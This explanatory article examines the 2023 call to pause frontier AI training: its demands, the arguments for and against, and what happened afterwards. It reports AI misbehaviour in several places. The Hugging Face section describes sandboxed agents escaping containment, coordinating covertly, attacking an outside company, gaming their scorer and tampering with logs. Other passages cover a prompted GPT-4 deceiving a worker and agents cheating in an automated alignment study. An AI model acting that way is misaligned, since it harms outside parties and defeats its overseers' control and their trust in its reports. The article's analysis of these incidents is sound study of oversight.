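# Pausing advanced AI development: the arguments, and what outsiders can know about frontier training

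## What did the 2023 letter ask for?

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to training AI systems above a stated level, while other work on AI may go on. The best-known call for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. It also asked that the pause be public and verifiable. People have argued ever since about whether such a pause would make anyone safer, but they have given less attention to the separate question of whether outsiders could tell that the companies had really stopped.

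### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples, mostly from the internet. They then pretrain the model, which is a network of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths (the "weights"). During pretraining, the model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs).

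Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs more work before it is much use to a customer. Next comes post-training, in which developers train the model further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and successful attempts earn a reward that makes similar behaviour more likely. The reward may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Between rounds of post-training, developers run evaluations, which test what the model can do or how it tends to behave, and they continue until they are satisfied with the results.

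Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters for harmful content and web access, and deploy it. Internal deployment, for the company's own use, may begin before the public knows the model exists. External deployment makes the model available to customers or the public. At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. Updates follow, often through further training of the same model.

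So training has no single end date. How models improve has also changed. For most of the past decade, they improved mainly because developers made the initial training larger. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them. The 2023 letter reflects the earlier period, when it was written.

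The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* explains. Larger datasets and more intricate models both push the total up. The arithmetic is simple:

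training compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

A hypothetical training run on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), would use roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days. "Compute" is a looser term that can also mean the speed of chips or the chips themselves.

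### The demands, clause by clause

The letter opens with its reasons, chiefly that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. It then cites OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast the compute used for new models grew. The institute replied that the point had come. It cited the limit on compute growth in support of a halt, although such a limit is a form of pacing, which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without halting training.

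The letter asked "all AI labs" to pause, but hardly any of them could train a model beyond GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which followed on 31 March, describes the target as a very small pool of actors. The letter asked for the pause to include "all key actors" but did not list them.

Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on 29 March that the letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Two days later, the Future of Life Institute answered that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number. The same answers also referred to models "larger than GPT-4", although a model's size is not the same as its training compute.

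Even with compute as the agreed measure, a rival laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to guess the limit, because OpenAI had not published the details of GPT-4. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, described this lack of disclosure as a departure from normal practice in the same week as the campaign. A limit based on capability would have been even harder to apply, since a developer can estimate compute before a training run begins but finds out what a model can do only by training it.

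The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, starting immediately. It set no maximum length and no test for deciding when the pause could end. In its FAQ, the institute conceded that the work it wanted done would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped the pause would help channel the political will for it. A company could therefore have paused for six months, resumed training in late September 2023 with nothing agreed, and claimed with some justification to have done what the letter asked.

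The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" but, as Kahn noticed, did not explain how anyone would verify it. The institutions it wanted governments to build in parallel with the pause included oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and of large pools of computing power, but anyone checking on the pause would have needed something of that kind from the first day.

The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not put a pause in place quickly. It does not name the governments, specify the legal means, or set a deadline for the laboratories. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposed the letter, wrote on Twitter that a moratorium had no realistic chance without government enforcement, and that such enforcement would be awful innovation policy. A footnote to the letter cites human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments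 that make pathogens more dangerous) as precedents. The institute's FAQ adds the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA after halting some of their experiments.

**What to do in the meantime.** Laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts to audit and oversee them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and the footnote meant to support it cites something a good deal milder, a principle of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) under which AI systems should pose no *unreasonable* safety risk. Developers were also to help policymakers speed up the building of:

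- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of capable systems and of computing power
- ways to tell real from synthetic content and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

Nearly all other AI work could continue under the proposed pause. The institute wrote that it did not seek to ban AI research in general or systems already on the market. It wanted laboratories to focus on making existing systems more accurate, safe, interpretable and aligned (pursuing what their developers and users intend), among other qualities. In 2023 the difference between improving a model and training a more powerful one was fairly clear, because training a more powerful one usually meant a larger pretraining run. The difference is much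 less clear now that so much of the gain in capability comes from post-training. A company could keep using reinforcement learning to make an old model more "accurate" until it had, in effect, a new one.

### Who signed, and what happened

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several organisations concerned with AI. Other signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. A copy of the letter made on 5 May 2023 shows 27,565 signatures, fewer than the total of more than 30,000 given in the newsletter of 31 March. The institute admitted that the letter had reached social media too early and that people had maliciously added false names, which may account for the difference. It also acknowledged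 that not every signatory agreed with the whole text.

No general pause followed. In *The Pause Letter*, the institute's review one year on, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure for still larger systems. Individual companies did hold back some of their work in 2026, but this was far from a joint stop by all the key actors. The Kyrgyz news site 24.kg, in *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом*, reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and that OpenAI had proposed common standards for the industry.

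### Two other texts from the same spring

Readers often confuse the letter with two other 2023 texts that asked for different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI for some twenty years, thought six months was far too short. His TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), argued that making superhuman intelligence safe could reasonably take thirty years or more, and that humanity would get no second attempt if the first failed. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and wanted the large GPU clusters shut down.

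Yudkowsky specified several details that the institute had left open. He proposed a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, to be lowered over the years as training methods grew more efficient. Governments would monitor compliance by tracking every GPU sold. They would enforce the cap through international agreements and, as a last resort, would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement.

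The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence urging the whole world to treat possible human extinction from AI as a priority, in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not ask anyone to stop training or set a threshold or timetable, which probably helps explain who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, announced that the signatories included the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three appears among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute printed with its letter, though Bengio and Russell signed both texts. A signature on the statement is evidence that someone takes the danger seriously, but it should not be counted as support for a pause.

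### Kinds of pause

By the autumn of 2023, "pause" referred to so many plans that people who agreed that AI was dangerous were misunderstanding each other. Scott Alexander's October 2023 essay *Pause For Thought* reviews a debate among such people and sorts their positions into five groups.

| Kind | How it would start | How it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Pause | Someone asks AI companies to stop now | After six months, or some longer period |
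| Surgical Pause | The leading laboratories stop just before they would build dangerous AI | Just before less careful rivals catch up |
| Regulatory Pause | Governments halt frontier models while they set up a regulator | Once the regulator exists and can examine new models |
| Total Stop | Governments ban the training of advanced AI altogether | No planned end; cheaper chips and better methods would eventually make the ban unenforceable |
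| No Pause | It does not start; development continues at its current rate | Does not apply |

The 2023 letter's proposal is a Simple Pause in this scheme, though its list of work for governments includes some of the Regulatory Pause. Alexander reports that the debate's organisers could not find one participant to defend the Simple Pause, although many participants had signed the letter. He thought the letter was a watered-down compromise that people had signed to show support for some stronger position. One practical objection was that companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so they could observe the pause without giving anything up.

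Holly Elmore, who was then organising protests for a pause, thought that this sorting relied too much on the opponents' terms. She told Alexander that most people campaigning for a pause wanted a long one, during which researchers might solve alignment or governments might pass effective rules. She said a long pause would at least keep everyone alive if alignment turned out to be impossible.

The Surgical Pause resembles the conditional pause, which is a commitment to stop only if a stated danger sign appears or a stated safeguard is missing. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for very slightly less than two years. He concedes that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead is. A laboratory could carry out such a pause without a treaty or an agreement with its competitors. The participants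 mostly agreed that a wider pause would need governments to ban models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as the amount used for GPT-4, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that did not join.

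## Why do some people want a pause?

Most people who want a pause in AI development make roughly the same argument:

1. The capabilities of AI systems are growing faster than people's ability to understand and control them.
2. The harm that could follow is very large and hard to reverse.
3. Competition keeps any one developer from stopping alone.
4. So the developers need to stop together.

They also assume that researchers and governments would make good use of the time, which is the subject of the next section.

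### Who argues what

The 2023 letter contains all four steps. The Future of Life Institute wrote that nobody should develop powerful AI systems without well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence should rise with the size of the possible effects. Some of the harms listed in the letter are bad but familiar, such as a flood of propaganda or the automation of fulfilling jobs. Others are permanent, such as nonhuman minds replacing humanity. The claim that the harm is hard to reverse depends on the permanent ones.

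Yudkowsky worried that once AI surpassed human intelligence, people would have no chance to recover from a first mistake. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger, although he thought a six-month pause was better than nothing. His estimate of thirty years for making such systems safe is imprecise because it rests on an analogy. Researchers took more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought safety could easily take half as long.

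Writers on the EA Forum examined the argument more closely in September 2023. The site hosts discussion about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists the posts, which Scott Alexander later sorted into five positions. David Manheim, Rob Bensinger and Holly Elmore all favoured some kind of stop, for different reasons.

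In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) focused mainly on competition. He argued that a halt by a single company or country would not be credible without assurances, would probably do little about the wider race, and would favour the least responsible developers. He therefore wanted an agreement between countries and international companies.

In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) gave a technical reason for a pause. He wrote that people have little idea how to make smarter-than-human systems reliable or safe, and will have very little time to find out once such systems exist and begin to spread. Manheim had objected to companies stopping alone, an objection that has force only if it matters who builds these systems first. Bensinger only partly accepted its premise about competition. He thought the leading companies might buy years in which to arrange an enforced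 international pause if they suspended work, and he did not worry much about careless rivals taking the lead. A careful developer that got there first might avoid destroying the world itself, he argued, but it still could not safely use its system to stop others from building theirs, so it would have done no more good than by shutting down.

Elmore mainly wanted to shift the burden of proof, so that developers would have to show that a system is safe, rather than everyone else having to show that it is dangerous. She also thought a pause by all developers was practical, because few companies could train frontier models and Nvidia had a near monopoly on the chips.

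### How likely, and for how long?

The advocates hold very different views of the odds.

| | Catastrophe without a stop | Length of the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | No figure; "profound risks" | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky | Everyone will die | Indefinite, probably decades |
| Bensinger | Future systems will "likely" disempower and kill humanity | Decades, enforced by governments |
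| Manheim | Large risk, very uncertain | Indefinite for each dangerous type of system, with review |
| Elmore | High enough that developers should have to prove safety | Indefinite and global, until it is safe to proceed |

Commenters on the EA Forum sometimes put Yudkowsky's estimate at 99% or more, but that number comes from them, not from him. Bensinger was less sure about the timing than about the outcome. He put a fair amount of probability on systems becoming that dangerous within five years, and quite a lot on it happening within fifteen.

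Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later gave the stop a different goal. According to a footnote quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and his colleague Nate Soares did not think humanity should attempt to solve alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted, so the stop would have no foreseeable end date.

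Manheim proposed a moratorium with no fixed end date, but not a permanent one. Safety experts would help govern it, and the rules for a type of system would relax once they agreed it was safe enough. He wanted every country to pass a law banning the training or deployment of systems larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed them. He considered a voluntary six-month pause more of a distraction than a serious proposal, and suspected that companies would carry on as before and only delay releases slightly.

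In the comments under Bensinger's post, Bensinger and Manheim argued about whether a short pause was worth having. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away. If progress speeds up after a two-year pause, the danger might arrive eighteen months after the pause ends. That is only six months later than it would have come without a pause, and the final stretch would be more abrupt. Bensinger argued that nobody was going to solve alignment in three years with or without a pause, so the extra six months were worth having as time to get governments to step in. Manheim answered that it was reasonable to prefer a 50% chance of controlling AI with three steady years to a 10% chance with the pause, and that he did not understand how anyone could be so confident of doom. But he did not think the risk was tolerable either, and wrote that even a 0.05% chance of catastrophe would be reason to insist that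 other people check a developer's work.

Elmore argued against waiting to pause until just before superintelligence, which some people favored because researchers could then study the most relevant systems. She doubted that anyone knows where that point is, and she wanted a margin in case somebody broke the pause. Campaigners also could not plan to win support at the last moment, because nobody knew how long it would take.

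### Competition as a game between two developers

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute suggested that the laboratories would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to keep training larger models. It thought a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. A simple game-theory model shows when such a commitment would be enough.

Every month, developers A and B each choose whether to pause or continue. The payoffs are only illustrative, and A's payoff is listed first in each pair.

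| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple model, two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue, and higher scores mean better outcomes. If both pause, they avoid a dangerous race and get 3 each. If both continue, they get 1 each. If only one continues, it takes the lead and gets 4, while the other gets 0. A does better by continuing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1, although both would prefer 3. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to pause do not help, because even a developer that fully believes its rival's promise gains by breaking its own.

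Now let each developer see what the other is doing. Each announces that it will pause for six months, but will start again as soon as it catches the other training. Keeping the bargain earns 6 × 3 = 18. A developer that cheats from the first day earns 4 a month until its rival notices, and 1 a month after that. If the rival takes *k* months to notice, the cheat earns

4*k* + (6 − *k*) = 3*k* + 6

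If cheating is detected after one month, it yields 9, half as much as honesty. After four months it yields 18, the same as honesty, and with any longer delay cheating yields more.

A fixed end date encourages cheating even when detection is quick. In the sixth and final month, a cheat gets 4 instead of 3 and the rival has no time left to respond. A rival that expects this may as well cheat in the fifth month, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. An open-ended pause avoids this problem. If there is always a nine-in-ten chance that the pause will last another month, cheating from the start is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than ten months.

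Some advocates would dispute the table's value of 4 for continuing alone. The institute denied that anybody "wins" by launching powerful and potentially uncontrollable systems, and Yudkowsky, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called this kind of AI a technology that can have no true owner. If the developers agree, and continuing alone is worth only 2, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to continue if the other continues. Their choices then depend on how much they trust each other to pause. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* to A and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should pause when *p* is above one half.

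Bensinger wrote that a concrete, detailed statement from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could fairly easily make him 75% confident that it had suspended frontier development, though its word alone might not get him to 95%. In the game just described, 75% is more than enough. But if being left behind is ruinous, with a payoff of −4 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to five sixths, or about 83%, and a company's word is no longer enough. Developers that fear the technology itself therefore need less proof of each other's conduct than developers that mainly fear losing.

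*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have a developer pause certain work when its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would receive notice and pause related work, and all of them would resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. The scheme relies on the first developer to report a result that will cost it money.

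One commenter on Bensinger's post thought the temptation to continue was too strong for any agreement to overcome. He compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and asked whether anyone in the last 150 years had successfully paused a technology even 1% as useful. Another commenter offered the example of vaccine challenge trials, which deliberately expose volunteers to a disease. One estimate put their value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion, more than the three big AI laboratories were then worth together. The first commenter replied that a vaccine company cannot charge anything close to that, whereas an AI company can sell its systems' labour and keep the money. He is probably right about the incentives, but governments could change them with penalties.

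### The evidence in 2023

When the letter appeared, the claims about lost control and irreversible harm were mostly forecasts. The institute said in its FAQ that it assumed artificial general intelligence (AI that rivals the best humans at almost any task) was possible and might come sooner than many expected, and acknowledged that it might be wrong. The incidents it could cite were small, and people were directing the AI in both. In 2022, researchers had shown that a model meant for designing drugs could generate novel biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented that GPT-4 could, with prompting, trick a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots.

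There is reasonable evidence that capabilities are growing. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, and originally found that this length doubled about every seven months. Understanding and control are much harder to measure, so the claim that they are falling behind is a matter of judgement. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, thought alignment research was far from lagging behind capabilities. She pointed out that developers had used human feedback to turn ungovernable language models into helpful assistants.

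### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a common test of hacking ability, to evaluate AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but the agents found a way to communicate and together broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. According to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026), within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked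 across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two. The count of 1,200 covers 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as the incident, although Wijk and colleagues list dates back to 26 June as within their scope. At least one agent decided to take no part after working out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent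 investigation of agents’ behavior*.

This is much better evidence for the first premise than anyone had in 2023. A leading developer lost control of hundreds of its own systems at once during a test, and they harmed a company outside the test. Pursuing a better score was enough to lead the agents to do this, without any grand or hostile aim.

A sceptic can accept all these facts and draw a milder lesson, that the remedy is stronger isolation and better scoring. OpenAI gave the agents a hacking test in sandboxes that failed to contain them, and the agents hacked the test itself. People found out, and the damage was the kind that computer security staff already deal with. But researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that improved security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is another forecast, though a real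 case supports it.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established why the agents behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run all the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI left some matters undisclosed. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to say whether more capable systems would do this more or less often. The attack also provides very little evidence about the risk of extinction, because the harm was limited and people could respond to it.

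### Public opinion

Elmore's case for campaigning relied on polls of American adults. In the week after the letter, the polling company YouGov found that 58% to 61% supported a pause on AI research, depending on how it framed the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated the poll and got 51%. In a later poll, from 21 to 27 August 2023, 58% favoured a six-month pause.

A YouGov poll with the AI Policy Institute, released on 11 August 2023, found larger majorities for vaguer statements. Of those polled, 82% said that AI development should go slowly and deliberately, and 76% worried about extinction from machine intelligence. Going slowly is closer to pacing than to a pause, so the 82% should not count as support for stopping. All these polls predate the events of 2026.

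A commenter objected that Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. He cited an international Ipsos survey that asked people whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". The United States was among the most pessimistic countries. Elmore replied that the question was about present products, not future danger, and that she would have agreed with the statement herself.

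Expert opinion is harder to judge from this material. By 31 March 2023, the institute counted more than 1,500 professors among the signatories, but a petition includes only people who agree with it, so the count doesn't show what share of experts hold that view.

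## Would the time gained make AI safer?

Any pause postpones whatever harm AI would do, and Elmore considered this a large part of the case for a long pause. A short pause needs more justification because the same systems arrive a few months later, so its value depends mostly on what people do in the meantime.

### What the time was for

The 2023 letter proposed that the laboratories spend the pause on shared safety protocols, with outside audits. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) made recommendations for governments. The institute wanted time for people to understand the systems better, but its main worry was that competition pushed developers to hurry, while "the levers of governance are generally slow and deliberate".

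It made seven recommendations. Outside auditors would test general-purpose models for dangers such as use in weapons, and nobody could deploy a high-risk system without a certificate. A developer would have to complete a risk assessment before getting large amounts of computing power, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to an unauthorised training run. National agencies would decide which models needed oversight. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. The other three recommendations covered leaked models, standards for AI-generated content, and money for technical safety research.

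Only the last of these is about research. The rest is mostly legislation and administration, which governments rarely finish in six months. The institute seemed to know this, since it called AI governance "perennial" and expected the work to continue far beyond any pause. It also described its request to the laboratories differently from the letter, now asking them to pause until they had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which could take years. It wanted governments to act whether or not the laboratories paused, so the brief is a better argument for regulation than for a pause.

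### Research needs something to study

Nora Belrose's contribution to the 2023 debate, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, disputed that safety researchers would make good use of a pause. According to *Pause For Thought*, she thought they needed advanced models to experiment on. Without a model that has a given fault, researchers can only guess at how to fix it. Her evidence was the armchair research done before there were any interesting AI systems, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She thought this research was wrong and had left the field with dead-end ideas that still confused it. She also predicted that safety researchers would need government permission during a pause, in case their work made models more capable, and that this would slow them down a great deal.

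Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that Bostrom got some things right and had even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Scott Alexander summarized the long argument that followed by saying that Bostrom had made some useful theoretical points, but that most of his practical speculations now looked outdated. This partly supports Belrose, since theory done without models had some value but was a poor guide to what to do.

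Research could continue during a pause because existing models would still be available to study. GPT-4 was less than a month old when the letter appeared, and nobody had come close to studying it fully. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, similarly argued that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, researchers could keep studying the ones they have. Belrose's objection therefore has little force against a six-month pause, but it gets stronger as the pause gets longer and has a lot of force against thirty years with nothing newer than GPT-4.

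It is harder to settle how much researchers can learn about strong models from weak ones. Belrose was encouraged by how well developers had taught language models to behave. Others, including Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, suggested that this kind of training might produce a system that says nice things to the people with power over it while secretly having other goals. If they were right, GPT-4's good behaviour was little reassurance about stronger models. Researchers would then have reason to want stronger models to test, and just as much reason to fear building them.

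Institutions may need time even if researchers do not. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 by a former White House staffer, reports that the US government had begun to hold back new model releases, but companies could not find out what standard they had to meet because officials did not know either. The author knew nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. Officials had hired someone with that experience to run the government's AI standards centre, but fired him within days.

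This was more than three years after the letter. Governments had six months in 2023 even without a pause, then another two and a half years, and the United States still had no standard. An advocate can say that this delay proves how badly governments needed a pause. But officials seem to have finally acted because they were alarmed by what a new model could do, and a pause at the time of GPT-4 would have given them more time without that alarm.

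### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or hacking. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

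By September 2026 he thought the picture was "totally different". Current models show many of the faults that researchers worry about, so researchers have something to investigate. He believed that if developers used an extra year or two to advance alignment before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wanted the effort to go into more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

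AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and then Hugging Face was attacked. Both developments alarmed Amodei. He worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. However, he was asking for pacing, not a pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

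Amodei's argument undercuts the 2023 letter where research is concerned, because the pause it proposed would have come too early. Suppose that models become advanced enough to teach researchers about the danger at the start of 2026, and that dangerous models arrive at the start of 2028. Researchers have two years. A six-month pause in 2023 delays both dates by six months, so they still have two years. The same pause late in 2026 delays only the second date, so they have two and a half. This assumes that developers do not catch up afterwards.

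Governments, by contrast, can start writing audit rules or staffing an agency at any time, so a pause in 2023 would have given them the full six months. Amodei's comparison with bacteria does not apply to this work, which was most of what the institute wanted. The letter answered his question with a list, though he wrote as if it had no answer. The fair criticism of the list is that people in 2023 would have been writing rules for systems they had not seen.

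His argument is also a problem for Belrose. She and Amodei agree that researchers need capable models, but her optimism rested on how well the models of 2023 behaved. If those models were like bacteria, their good behaviour proved very little. He may have been too dismissive of them, since GPT-4 could already deceive a worker when people prompted it to. Still, that fell far short of agents attacking a company for days on their own initiative.

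### One or two years, or many?

The AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI development might unfold, thinks Amodei has asked for too little. Amodei had written that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published the day after the second essay, Lifland (2026) replied that this would take many years of slowdown. The group did not believe anyone was within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI helping to do the research. Lifland thought a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement, since it would far outlast the American lead over China.

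Part of this disagreement is about how low the risk has to be. In 2023, Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. If each extra year halves the remaining risk, it falls to 5% after two years, which is a great reduction, as Amodei says. But it takes five years to get below 1%. If each year removes only a fifth of the remaining risk, it falls to about 13% after two years and takes fourteen years to get below 1%. These yearly rates are invented, but they show how someone can think an extra year is valuable and still think a year or two is nowhere near enough.

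The rest of the disagreement is about whether solving alignment takes careful work or a scientific discovery. Amodei's second essay puts a lot of weight on how carefully developers train a model, look inside it, and hold it back when something looks wrong. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But he did not think that good operations and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence, and he complained that Amodei asserts they would be without arguing for it. A company can do a lot of careful work in a year, but nobody can say how long a scientific discovery will take.

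### How fast can safety research go?

Both sides have to guess how much researchers could get done in a year, and AI may now change the answer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that a shortage of human researchers was holding back progress on alignment. They built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

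In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this on a wider range of problems. They chose ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each fault, they picked a small open model that showed it and had a team of agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, try to train the fault away.

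Four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and posted the score where the other agents could read it. A separate AI monitor checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

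The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Every fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test, which rewards improvement across all of them. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third scores 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

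The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. They also improved results for all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked in models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to come up with a method. On the seven faults the researchers worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150.

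The contest was uneven because the humans submitted an idea and had no chance to revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Anthropic, which was testing its own product, acknowledged that the comparison was not direct. Its summary suggests having the agents find promising methods and people refine them.

Chen and colleagues then asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after all of Anthropic's alignment training. The result is impressive, but both figures come from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on, and they cover only the ten faults.

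The researchers found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these became a reported result. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because such attempts still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning, but it warned that this might not be true of future models.

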